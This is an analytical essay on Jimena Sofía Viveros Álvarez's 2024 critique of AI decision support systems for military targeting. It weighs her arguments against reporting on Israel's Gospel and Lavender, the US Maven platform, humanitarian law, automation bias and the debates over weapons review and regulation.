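# Viveros Álvarez on the risks and inefficacy of AI support for military targeting

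## The essay, the systems it criticises and the law it applies

An AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software that analyses data and gives people recommendations. Armed forces use such systems in logistics, maintenance and planning, and several now use them to recommend whom or what to attack. The software applies no force itself, and a person decides whether to act on its output. Most of the dispute is about how much that person's review can achieve when the software proposes targets faster than anyone can study them.

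The Mexican lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez published her essay on AI support for military targeting on 4 September 2024 on Humanitarian Law & Policy, a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She was then a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and chief of staff to a justice of Mexico's Supreme Court. Her author page on the blog also lists work at the International Criminal Court and the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and an unfinished doctorate on AI and autonomous weapons.

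Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that armed forces should not rely on AI decision support systems (AI DSS) to identify, select and engage targets, because the systems will always make errors, their users will defer to them and their speed will multiply the harm. She concludes that effective human judgment is a "hard requirement" before and throughout any operation, and that states should review AI DSS as rigorously as they review weapons, but she does not call for a ban. A military could in principle meet both demands and keep using the software, so her conclusion is somewhat weaker than her initial argument.

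The post is part of the blog's series on AI in military decisions. Ingvild Bode and Ishmael Bhila had written about algorithmic bias the day before. A week earlier, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl had argued for AI that supports human decision-makers without replacing them, a milder position than Viveros Álvarez's. Two older posts, by Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds in October 2023 and by Bode in March 2024, had discussed some of the same issues.

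### How a target is developed, and where the software enters

Targeting is a cycle that staff repeat throughout a campaign. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, break it into designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets, and note that software can assist at each step. Computers have done so for decades. An older system might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that always gives the same answer for the same input. An AI decision support system instead extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, and its users often cannot trace how it reached a recommendation.

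In December 2024, former officials described to The Washington Post how Israel developed targets manually before the Gaza war. They said analysts identified a tunnel, a rocket launcher or a person, confirmed the finding with at least two independent sources and kept the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the proposed target before it entered the "target bank", a list of precise coordinates. Before a strike, staff still had to estimate the harm to civilians and choose a munition, and a commander had to approve the attack.

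Software can take over part of the work at almost any of these points. It can search satellite images for signs of digging, score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, or estimate how many civilians are in a building. It can also help after targets are approved. Andersin (2025) reports in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that Israel's Fire Factory calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. In human review, a person checks a target the software has recommended before anyone approves an attack.

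Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a hypothetical from Viveros Álvarez, a program follows the associates of a known enemy commander through surveillance, intercepted messages and social media, then recommends bombing the building where they live. As an AI DSS, the program shows an analyst its recommendation, and nobody dies unless people approve the attack and carry it out. If engineers install the same program in an armed drone and let the drone strike whomever the program matches, the drone is an autonomous weapon, although the program's accuracy may be unchanged. UN treaty talks have dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, and Viveros Álvarez complains that recommendation software has had much less attention.

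### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to a conflict may fight. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions, their protocols and customary rules. It applies to an attack whether a person or a program suggested the target.

The rule of distinction allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian who went to school with a militant or shares a chat group with one is still a civilian, and loses protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities. This rule is the one most directly at stake when software infers membership from a person's contacts.

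Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule contains no fixed ratio, so a commander has to weigh each attack on the information available beforehand. That judgment can depend heavily on an estimate of the number of people in a building. If a program gets the estimate wrong, a commander acting in good faith can misjudge whether the attack is proportionate.

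Forces must also take precautions in attack, which means doing everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so the law sets no minimum time for human review. Positive identification is narrower and comes from rules of engagement, the orders a military gives its own forces. Viveros Álvarez takes it to mean reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate, and treats it as one of the precautions. Neither she nor the rules express "reasonable certainty" as a percentage.

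Before any war begins, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It is debatable whether this requirement covers software that only makes recommendations, but Viveros Álvarez thinks it should.

### Gospel and Lavender

Viveros Álvarez names no AI system and no particular war, but she very probably had Gaza in mind. For her claim that AI supplies targets at an unprecedented rate, she links to an essay by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman on the pretence of precision in military AI. On the speed of AI DSS and the habits of their users, she links to two posts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, from December 2023 and April 2024. She also cites an Economist briefing of June 2024 on AI in warfare and, for the Secretary-General's warning about algorithms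 and life-and-death decisions, a UN News item from April 2024. These dates come soon after two waves of press reports on Israel's targeting software in Gaza, and her hypothetical about associates and their building resembles what the press had reported there, though none of her links leads to the press investigations themselves.

The first wave concerned the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had advertised the tool on 2 November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. Four weeks later, +972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call that drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. These sources said the Gospel's recommendations included the private homes of suspected militants, including junior ones. A former officer said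 someone looks over each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it.

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or roughly 430 a day, compared with about 100 to 120 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. These totals do not show how many targets the Gospel supplied, and Israel's leaders had also decided to fight a different kind of war. But sources from the earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after a few weeks, and a tool that refills the list removes that limit. An analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, at first argued that the Gospel played a modest part in targeting,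 but after the second wave of reports concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

That second wave, in April 2024, concerned Lavender, which marks people. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems during the war, and shared their accounts with The Guardian, which published them in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Four of the six said that Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90% of them accurate. On that basis, the army approved its sweeping use.

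An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. That figure holds only if the sample was representative of the full list, which is open to some doubt. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, the machine began marking police officers and civil defence workers. The peak list was also longer than pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing, though it included Islamic Jihad.

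The most damaging detail was how brief human review could be. One officer told Abraham they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human". According to the passage of Abraham's article excerpted by Longreads (2024), those seconds were for checking that the person Lavender had marked was male. Two sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. Commanders, not Lavender, set that allowance, and it probably led to many deaths even where the software had picked the right man.

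The IDF rejected most of this. In its reply to the newspaper, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike. In a longer statement that June, the IDF (2024) disputed reports that the two tools select targets autonomously. But the officers had described people approving the machine's output too quickly, not a machine that attacked by itself, and officers can skip a check even when a directive requires it.

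Outsiders had little evidence to settle the matter, and Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden, warns that the reporting on Lavender is limited and hard to verify. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts by asking what the program looked for, though nobody outside the IDF knew the actual criteria. If it searched only for men of fighting age connected to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus, its output would be little help in determining whether a person was a lawful target, and killing on that basis alone would be criminal.

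### Later reporting on Gaza

The Washington Post reported more details in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three of them said that Lavender gave each person a score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist, unless the IDF meant this denial very narrowly. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made a human-led process more accurate.

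The same investigation gives mixed evidence on human review. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. But at the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

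Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this investigation in a footnote saying that the early account of reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They are probably right that 20 seconds was not the general rule, because the figure comes from one officer's account of his or her own work, and three minutes is nine times as long. But the investigation also describes strikes with no corroboration, so it does not refute that officer. Review seems to have varied a great deal between units and phases of the war, and at its worst to have been close to what Abraham's sources described. The point about commanders is stronger, since the officers themselves said that the size of the list depended on the threshold someone chose. That places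 much of the responsibility on the people who chose the threshold rather than on the program, but it does not mean that the review was any more thorough.

Other reports covered tools beyond the two best known. Human Rights Watch (2024), six days after Viveros Álvarez's post, criticised four Israeli digital tools for their faulty data and inexact approximations. One of them used mobile phone locations to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. A soldier described a similar method to The Washington Post, in which software estimated how full a district's buildings were from the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower, and showed a green light at 25% occupancy or less. The method missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press finding that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen by March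 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the October attack. This figure measures the military's use of commercial AI, but not how much of that use related to targets.

### Ukraine and Project Maven

The review by Nadibaidze and colleagues, which covers developments up to September 2024, examines three publicly documented cases: Gaza, Ukraine and the US Project Maven. Ukraine's systems include Delta, GisArta and Kropyva. Kahn and colleagues write that these systems combine data from battlefield sensors, let soldiers query it and use algorithms to make recommendations from it.

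Project Maven started in 2017 as the Pentagon's flagship AI initiative and initially aimed to find objects in drone footage. It gave its name to the Maven Smart System, the US military's data and targeting platform. Palantir builds the platform, which combines intelligence feeds and helps staff develop targets. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command has since used the platform on a far larger scale in the 2026 war against Iran.

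## Viveros Álvarez's case against relying on AI to recommend targets

Viveros Álvarez's argument would apply to both Lavender and the Maven Smart System. It begins with how a program learns to recognise a target and ends with how little outsiders can find out when it misidentifies one. Several steps in her post need more support than she gives them, but most have a more modest version that is easier to defend.

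### Errors that come from the data

A program that recommends targets looks for similarities between new information and its training data. Viveros Álvarez argues that it therefore inherits the defects of that data. Gender bias in the data could lead a program to treat every civilian man as a combatant, and too little variety could lead it to single out an ethnic group. She also expects these programs to be brittle, meaning that they perform poorly in situations their training data did not contain. In her example, enemy fighters misuse one ambulance, and the program then treats all ambulances as legitimate targets.

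Viveros Álvarez also lists hallucinations, in which a program reports objects or patterns that do not exist, and misalignment. By misalignment she means that a program ranks a command above the constraints on it, so that eliminating enemy combatants outweighs protecting civilians. This is narrower than the usual meaning among AI researchers, who call a system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An enemy could also use adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause a wrong prediction, such as classifying a civilian building as a military objective. Bo and Dorsey (2024) point out in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, a post she links to, that the changes to an input can be too small for a person to notice. Finally, developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, some of which comes from other models. She calls the result a black box within a black box, because nobody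 can tell what the first model passed on to the second.

These failures belong to different kinds of software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. They expect face recognition tools to have trouble with bias about how people look, and programs that analyse intercepted speech to have trouble with local dialects. Viveros Álvarez's ambulance example suggests a program that classifies objects, while hallucination is mainly a problem of language models and other generative AI. Misalignment in her sense requires a program that plans or weighs options. A program that only gives each person a score has no plan in which a goal could outrank a constraint, though its users may well have one. For example, Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli official who told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by the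 number of targets they generated.

Viveros Álvarez's sources are just as mixed. She cites a Forbes column about an episode in which ChatGPT produced gibberish for brittleness, an IBM explainer for hallucinations, and a Medium post for the claim that AI will never be perfect. She reports no measured error rate for any targeting system, though militaries publish very few. But newer platforms combine several types of software, which makes it more reasonable to discuss those types together. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, applies computer vision to images and language processing to text, so it could fail in several of the ways she lists.

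On a charitable reading, this part of the essay lists failures to test for and warns that testing will not find them all. The warning seems right because, as Viveros Álvarez says, developers cannot recreate every battlefield situation in a laboratory. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, adds that data from one war may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another. But a commander cannot work out from these points how often a given program will be wrong about a target.

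### Contacts as evidence

Viveros Álvarez also objects that the program may flag people with remote or irrelevant links to the commander in her hypothetical, such as having attended the same school or having an acquaintance in common. The program might also find a pattern where none exists.

Weak links are dangerous even when they are somewhat informative, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 25,000 fighters live among 975,000 other adults, and a pattern of contacts appears in 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. A program that flags the pattern will list 22,500 fighters and 48,750 civilians, so fewer than a third of those listed are fighters. To bring the civilian share of the list down to 10%, the program could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 390. Because fighters are usually a small minority of a population, a program must flag only a very small share of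 civilians for its list to be even mostly right.

A person's contacts show whom they know, but that does not settle whether the rule of distinction allows an attack on them. More signals of the same kind can raise the odds that it does without answering the question. This point is stronger than Viveros Álvarez's school example, which is easy to dismiss because an actual system would combine many signals and nobody proposes to bomb a man because of his school. In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, Lucy Suchman likewise doubts the assumptions built into such systems about who is an imminent threat.

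Viveros Álvarez also writes that predictions from past behaviour lack context and may miss the circumstances at the moment of attack. A fighter who has since surrendered is no longer a lawful target, but his old phone records will not show that he surrendered. Human analysts also work from old and circumstantial evidence, so this is an argument for rechecking the evidence before an attack, whether a person or an AI system compiled it.

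### Why she distrusts human review

Viveros Álvarez accepts militaries' reply that a person makes the final decision, but thinks the AI's recommendation will very likely change what that person decides. She quotes a claim that military personnel under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction, and calls their failure to check the output thoroughly "automation bias". The term usually means a tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

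Here she conflates automation bias with action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. Bo and Dorsey distinguish the two. An officer with an action bias might approve a weak recommendation from a human analyst as quickly as one from a program. A better display of the program's uncertainty might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for a unit that prefers to strike.

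Even a diligent reviewer may have no independent information to check a recommendation against. Human Rights Watch describes a decision-maker who applies the law to a picture of the situation that he or she cannot test, and that may contain errors the screen does not show. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the stronger claim that some systems reduce the person to a "nominal input" who authorises attacks without legal or moral reflection.

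Viveros Álvarez's concern about deference applies even if reviewers reject some recommendations, as long as they miss more errors than the approval process allows for. Experiments on automation bias can test this. But deference causes additional deaths only where the program is less reliable than the reviewer would have been alone. A reviewer who overrules a correct recommendation to leave a building off the target list also makes a fatal mistake. Her argument about deference therefore depends on how accurate the program is compared with its users, and she offers no evidence on that.

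### Speed and volume

The most important part of the essay is a reply to someone who has rejected everything so far. Even if a military could demonstrate a low margin of error, Viveros Álvarez argues, a system that supplies targets at an unprecedented rate would still put thousands of civilian lives at risk. Speed also makes review worse in her view, until human control amounts to pressing a button. She does no arithmetic, but the claim is easy to write down:

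Wrong targets approved = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

The figures below are illustrative and describe no real system.

| Recommendations a day | Error rate | Errors that reviewers miss | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 1 |
| 50 | 5% | 20% | 0.5 |

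The first two rows show her argument. The faster system has half the error rate but makes 20 times as many recommendations, so ten times as many wrong targets get through. If reviewers also become less careful under the load, as in the third row, the number rises to 30 a day. With equally careful reviewers, the faster system would need an error rate of 0.5% to get back to one wrong target a day.

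A military could truthfully report an improvement from the same numbers. If reviewers approve every correct recommendation, the slow process approves 45 right targets and 1 wrong one, and the fast process approves 950 right and 10 wrong. The share of approved targets that are wrong falls from about one in 46 to one in 96, so each attack is more likely to hit the right target. But the number of wrong targets approved grows tenfold, which critics could cite just as truthfully.

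The last row shows where the argument can fail. If a force was going to attack 50 targets a day anyway, halving the error rate halves the number of mistakes, and refusing the software would lead to more deaths. Her conclusion therefore depends on the number of attacks rising. It rises if a shortage of targets was limiting attacks, as some of +972 Magazine's sources said of Israel's earlier wars in Gaza. It may not rise if the limit is the supply of aircraft and munitions, or government orders. In that case, a longer list might even help commanders choose better targets.

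The formula also counts only mistaken targets, leaving out bystanders killed in attacks on the right ones. Including them would strengthen her case, because those deaths can increase with the number of strikes even if the program never makes an error. Viveros Álvarez does not separate the two kinds of harm. If she had, she could have argued that a much faster supply of targets endangers civilians without claiming that the software will always be fallible.

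She also claims that AI in targeting decisions could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons, especially in cities. This is plausible because an autonomous drone can attack only with what it carries, whereas a force can use all its aircraft and guns against a list of recommended targets. Still, this is a claim about what could happen, and she gives no numbers for either category.

Human Rights Watch draws a legal conclusion from the same concern. Time pressure can limit which precautions are feasible, but the organisation argues that a military cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions if it created the pressure itself by choosing a faster method. This argument is a useful addition to the essay because it gives a commander a reason to slow the process down even if the program's error rate is low or unknown.

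### Personal data and biometrics

A program that scores a large population needs data on that population, and much of it comes from civilian life. Viveros Álvarez worries that the models technology companies are selling to armed forces have probably already been trained on names, addresses and telephone numbers, or on biometrics (measurements of a person's body or behaviour). Militaries could then use that information as intelligence for targeting. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), she said at a conference in December 2024 that military and security agencies were already using data from civilian sources.

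The EU AI Act restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public spaces, but Viveros Álvarez knows of no equivalent rule for armed conflict, since the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not have such data in mind. She addresses this gap by arguing that human rights law continues to apply alongside international humanitarian law. Rules that apply only during the fighting would leave much of the problem unaddressed, because developers may collect the data and train the system before a war begins, and the effects on people's privacy can outlast it.

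The claim about commercial models depends heavily on the word "probably". A model trained on personal data is not a searchable file on everyone in it, and she cites no case in which an army extracted a target's details from one. The reported use of phone records and chat groups in Gaza fits her concern better. Human Rights Watch makes the legal argument more specific. It argues that any interference with privacy must be necessary, proportionate and in pursuit of a specific legitimate aim, and that militaries must not use data repurposed outside such an aim.

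This objection applies even to a perfectly accurate system, which could still rest on unlawful surveillance. It is also in slight tension with the rest of the essay, because better biometric data might reduce the number of people whom a program misidentifies. Viveros Álvarez anticipates that reply, but answers only that the systems would remain fallible and open to hacking. She could have said that some data should be off limits even if it makes targeting more accurate, which is a clearer position but harder to hold.

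### Secrecy, shifting figures and legal review

Outsiders usually cannot check a military's claims about its software, because armed forces often withhold the details of their systems and training data on grounds of national security. Viveros Álvarez thinks this makes outside oversight futile. She also distrusts any success rate a military advertises, because some systems keep learning from new data, which changes their performance. After civilians die, commanders can avoid responsibility by saying they believed the system was reliable.

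Secrecy makes AI systems hard to inspect, but armies also keep human sources and analysts' reports secret, and inspectors with security clearance could in principle examine both. The point about learning applies only to systems that update themselves in use, and a developer can instead freeze a model between releases and test each version. Even then, a success rate measured in one district may not hold in the next, because the people and the fighting are different. This supports a modest version of Viveros Álvarez's claim, that a single percentage should not reassure anyone for long.

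Viveros Álvarez says Article 36 reviews may not be sufficient for AI DSS, because the drafters did not design them to validate this kind of software and because militaries are already testing it in the field. She still wants the reviews, especially when the software feeds into a weapon system, because it affects decisions to use force whether or not it fires anything. There is some tension in demanding a procedure she doubts is sufficient, though an imperfect review before deployment could still find serious faults. Human Rights Watch makes the more practical objection that withdrawing a faulty system afterwards is not an adequate safeguard, since the military will by then have tested it on people.

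### Fallible compared with what?

Viveros Álvarez calls AI systems "immutably fallible". People are fallible too, and she expects AI to make errors partly because it is a product of human activity. Permanent fallibility cannot show that a targeting cell will kill more civilians with the software than without it. To show that, she would need to compare the two under similar orders and conditions, measuring both the share of attacks that are mistaken and the total harm.

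The literature on autonomous weapons contains the same dispute. According to *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to critics of these weapons, it is unclear whether the critics reject any comparison between people and machines or merely expect the machines to do worse. Two of the critics, Schwarz and Renic, call a side-by-side comparison unproductive. Viveros Álvarez cannot easily dismiss the comparison that way, because most of her essay is about mistakes and the civilian deaths they cause, which can be compared.

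She could also argue from human dignity. She ends by quoting the UN Secretary-General and Pope Francis, and the Pope objects on that ground. If it is wrong for an algorithm to have any part in deciding who dies, its error rate is irrelevant. But she does not develop this argument, and it would need some work to apply to software that leaves the decision to a person, so her best answer to the problem of comparison is the argument from volume. On that argument, using the machine would lead to more deaths even if it were more accurate than people.

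### Whether she is asking for a ban

Viveros Álvarez's "hard requirement" of effective human judgment is difficult to reconcile with her earlier statement that preserving human judgment in systems capable of selecting and engaging targets, along with the quality of their data, is currently "very difficult, if not unattainable". Taken literally, the two statements amount to a moratorium, because nobody may use the software without meeting a requirement that nobody can currently meet. This would not be a permanent ban, since "currently" leaves room for improvement and "very difficult" is not the same as impossible. The most charitable reading is that militaries must prove, before relying on the software, that their reviewers exercise real judgment.

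Viveros Álvarez's later statements about AI are mixed. In December 2024 she said that AI could have good applications in peace and security if people developed and used it responsibly. Two days later, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #184 AI in Warfare* (2024), she said nobody should use a technology without completely understanding and controlling its effects, especially when lives are at stake, which is a standard few weapons of any kind would meet.

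Viveros Álvarez took a more precise position in July 2026. In *Piercing the Veil*, she proposes an absolute prohibition on AI DSS "with no human oversight" and graduated regulation for systems with lesser risks (Viveros Álvarez, 2026). Her position is milder than that of Human Rights Watch, which wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet a list of conditions. The campaign group Article 36, in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, also wants states to stop using AI to generate targets, and would give individuals a right to keep their personal data out of such systems.

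But her prohibition may reach further than it first appears. She would also forbid generative AI in any safety-critical system, which could rule out language models in targeting however carefully people supervised them. An AI DSS by definition gives its recommendations to people, so hardly any such system has no human oversight at all. The prohibition would therefore do very little unless it also covered oversight that exists only on paper, and she does not say whether a 20-second check would count as real oversight.

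## The case for AI support, the positions in between and the autonomous weapons talks

Supporters of AI DSS compare targeting with and without the software, which Viveros Álvarez does not do. People who choose targets without it also kill civilians by mistake. The software can search far more data than a team of analysts, including data that might reveal civilians near a target, and a commander still decides whether to attack. If all of this holds in practice, refusing the software would lead to more deaths.

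### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. It was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, and the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded both correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and he concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

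A defender of AI DSS can fairly say that the passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied on the Aegis readings. But Aegis supplied only readings and did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its large screens did not display altitude, so crew members had to read it from smaller ones and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. A program that combined the altitude, the code and the airline timetable to flag a probable airliner might well have prevented the attack. That is a good argument for building such a program, but it does not show that the targeting software militaries now use is reliable.

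The political scientist P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), treats the same disaster as an example of too much trust in a computer, because the ship's screens marked the aircraft as hostile. Fogarty's findings fit that reading poorly, since the crew had made the identification themselves. The findings do lend some support to Viveros Álvarez's argument about speed. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and accurate data did not help a crew with so little time to check it.

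### What militaries ask the software to do

The most striking figure in favour of AI DSS is that about 20 Maven users matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000. If the two cells handled about the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one handled roughly a hundred times as many. The comparison does not measure accuracy, since it omits the share of targets that were wrong and the number of civilians nearby. A smaller staff might check targets better if the software took over clerical work and left analysts more time to think, or much worse if the missing staff were the people who used to question each other's conclusions.

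Human Rights Watch reports that British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. British officials similarly presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so double the army's lethality.

Larry Lewis, a former US State Department adviser on protecting civilians, makes a more persuasive case. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), he and Andrew Ilachinski proposed software that would warn staff when civilians enter a target area or when it detects a protected symbol such as a red cross. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports his view that AI could reduce civilian harm if militaries asked for tools built to do that. That condition is important because a tool that finds targets faster will not necessarily be better at finding civilians.

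Protective tools of the kind Lewis wants have one clear advantage, which is that a false alarm about civilians usually only delays a strike, whereas a false identification of a militant can kill someone. They are dangerous when they miss people. If staff treat the absence of a warning as proof that a building is empty, a family inside may be in more danger than if the tool did not exist. Israel's phone-based occupancy estimates in Gaza carried this risk.

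Officials often answer such worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said so in March 2026 while praising how quickly AI tools sift data in the Iran campaign. They are right about responsibility, because a commander who orders an unlawful attack cannot blame a program. But we can't infer from this how many of the program's errors the commander will notice.

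A military that kept its number of attacks fixed and used AI mainly to find civilians and double-check targets would probably kill fewer people by mistake. Viveros Álvarez's argument about the volume of attacks would not apply in that case. The Maven comparison and the claims for ASGARD are about doing more with fewer people or in less time, so they are weak evidence for this kind of use.

### From supporting judgment to a moratorium

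The ICRC takes a milder position than Viveros Álvarez. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI list decision support, autonomous weapons and AI in cyber operations as three applications that cause particular concern. The ICRC wants AI to "support human decision-making, rather than impair or replace it". The word "impair" makes this standard stricter, because software can weaken an officer's judgment even when the officer formally makes the final decision. The ICRC does not explain in this document how a military should detect such impairment, so a commander could accept the principle and change very little.

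Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that these systems are benign aids that add to human decisions without influencing them. Using the reported Israeli systems as a case study, they argue that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could restrict or exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that the law expects people to make. They want regulators, militaries and technologists to widen a debate that has focused on autonomous weapons. Their argument is close to Viveros Álvarez's, but they focus more on where the software enters the targeting process and less on the claim that it will always be fallible.

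Viveros Álvarez also sat on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up in 2023. The commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), covers opportunities as well as risks, while her essay is almost entirely about risks. The commissioners mainly argue that states should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the design stage onwards and keep people responsible throughout its life. This assumes that a military can develop and use at least some of these systems responsibly. That assumption is hard to reconcile with her remark that preserving human judgment may be unattainable, but it fits better with her demand for rigorous reviews.

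A commission's report is a compromise among its members, so it is weak evidence that she had changed her mind. In July 2026 she proposed prohibiting AI DSS without human oversight, which suggests she still wanted firmer limits than good design alone would provide.

Human Rights Watch go further than any of these by calling for a moratorium. Before lifting it, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. Every system would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

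The requirement about mental capacity is the most useful of these, because it responds to the argument from volume and a military could test it, for example by planting known errors among the recommendations and slowing the process down when reviewers start to miss them. Explainability is a much harder condition to meet, because engineers often cannot explain how a large neural network reached a particular output. A strict reading would therefore keep the moratorium in force for years. The moratorium would also forbid using AI as the "basis" for a targeting decision, but it is not entirely clear when AI counts as one. An officer who confirms a recommendation with two independent human sources could say that the attack was based on those sources, even though nobody would have looked at the target without the software.

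### Whether recommendation software needs a weapons review

Software that only makes recommendations is hardly a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is about whether it is a "means" or "method" of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. Lawyers commonly use "means" for weapons and the systems a force uses to employ them, and "methods" for the ways it conducts hostilities.

The argument for review is that a program that proposes which buildings to bomb can shape an attack as much as the bomb does. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska defended a broad reading along these lines in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2021). One objection is that maps, radios and satellite photographs also shape attacks, and nobody expects a state to review every map. A workable rule might be to review only software whose output feeds directly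 into a decision to attack, such as a list of proposed targets or an estimate of civilian deaths, and to exclude software such as a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

Human Rights Watch point out that AI is usually part of a network of data, sensors and other software, and think that defining and regulating it as a single weapon is a mistake. This makes "method" the more promising term. Reviewers who examined only the program could approve it without learning that officers would spend 20 seconds on each recommendation. If they examined the method, they could also consider the staffing, the threshold for putting someone on the list and the evidence required to confirm a target. They would need to repeat the review when any of these changed, and few militaries would welcome that.

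Even if the broad reading of Article 36 prevailed, its effects would be limited. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers would also rarely reject a recommendation program, because a sufficiently careful force could use almost any such program lawfully. They would more likely approve it with conditions, such as a minimum standard of corroboration, and outsiders usually could not check whether the force met them. The duty to take precautions applies to each attack whether or not a state has reviewed the software.

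### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to ThePrint, the draft under discussion in March 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. An AI DSS falls outside that description as long as a person approves each attack.

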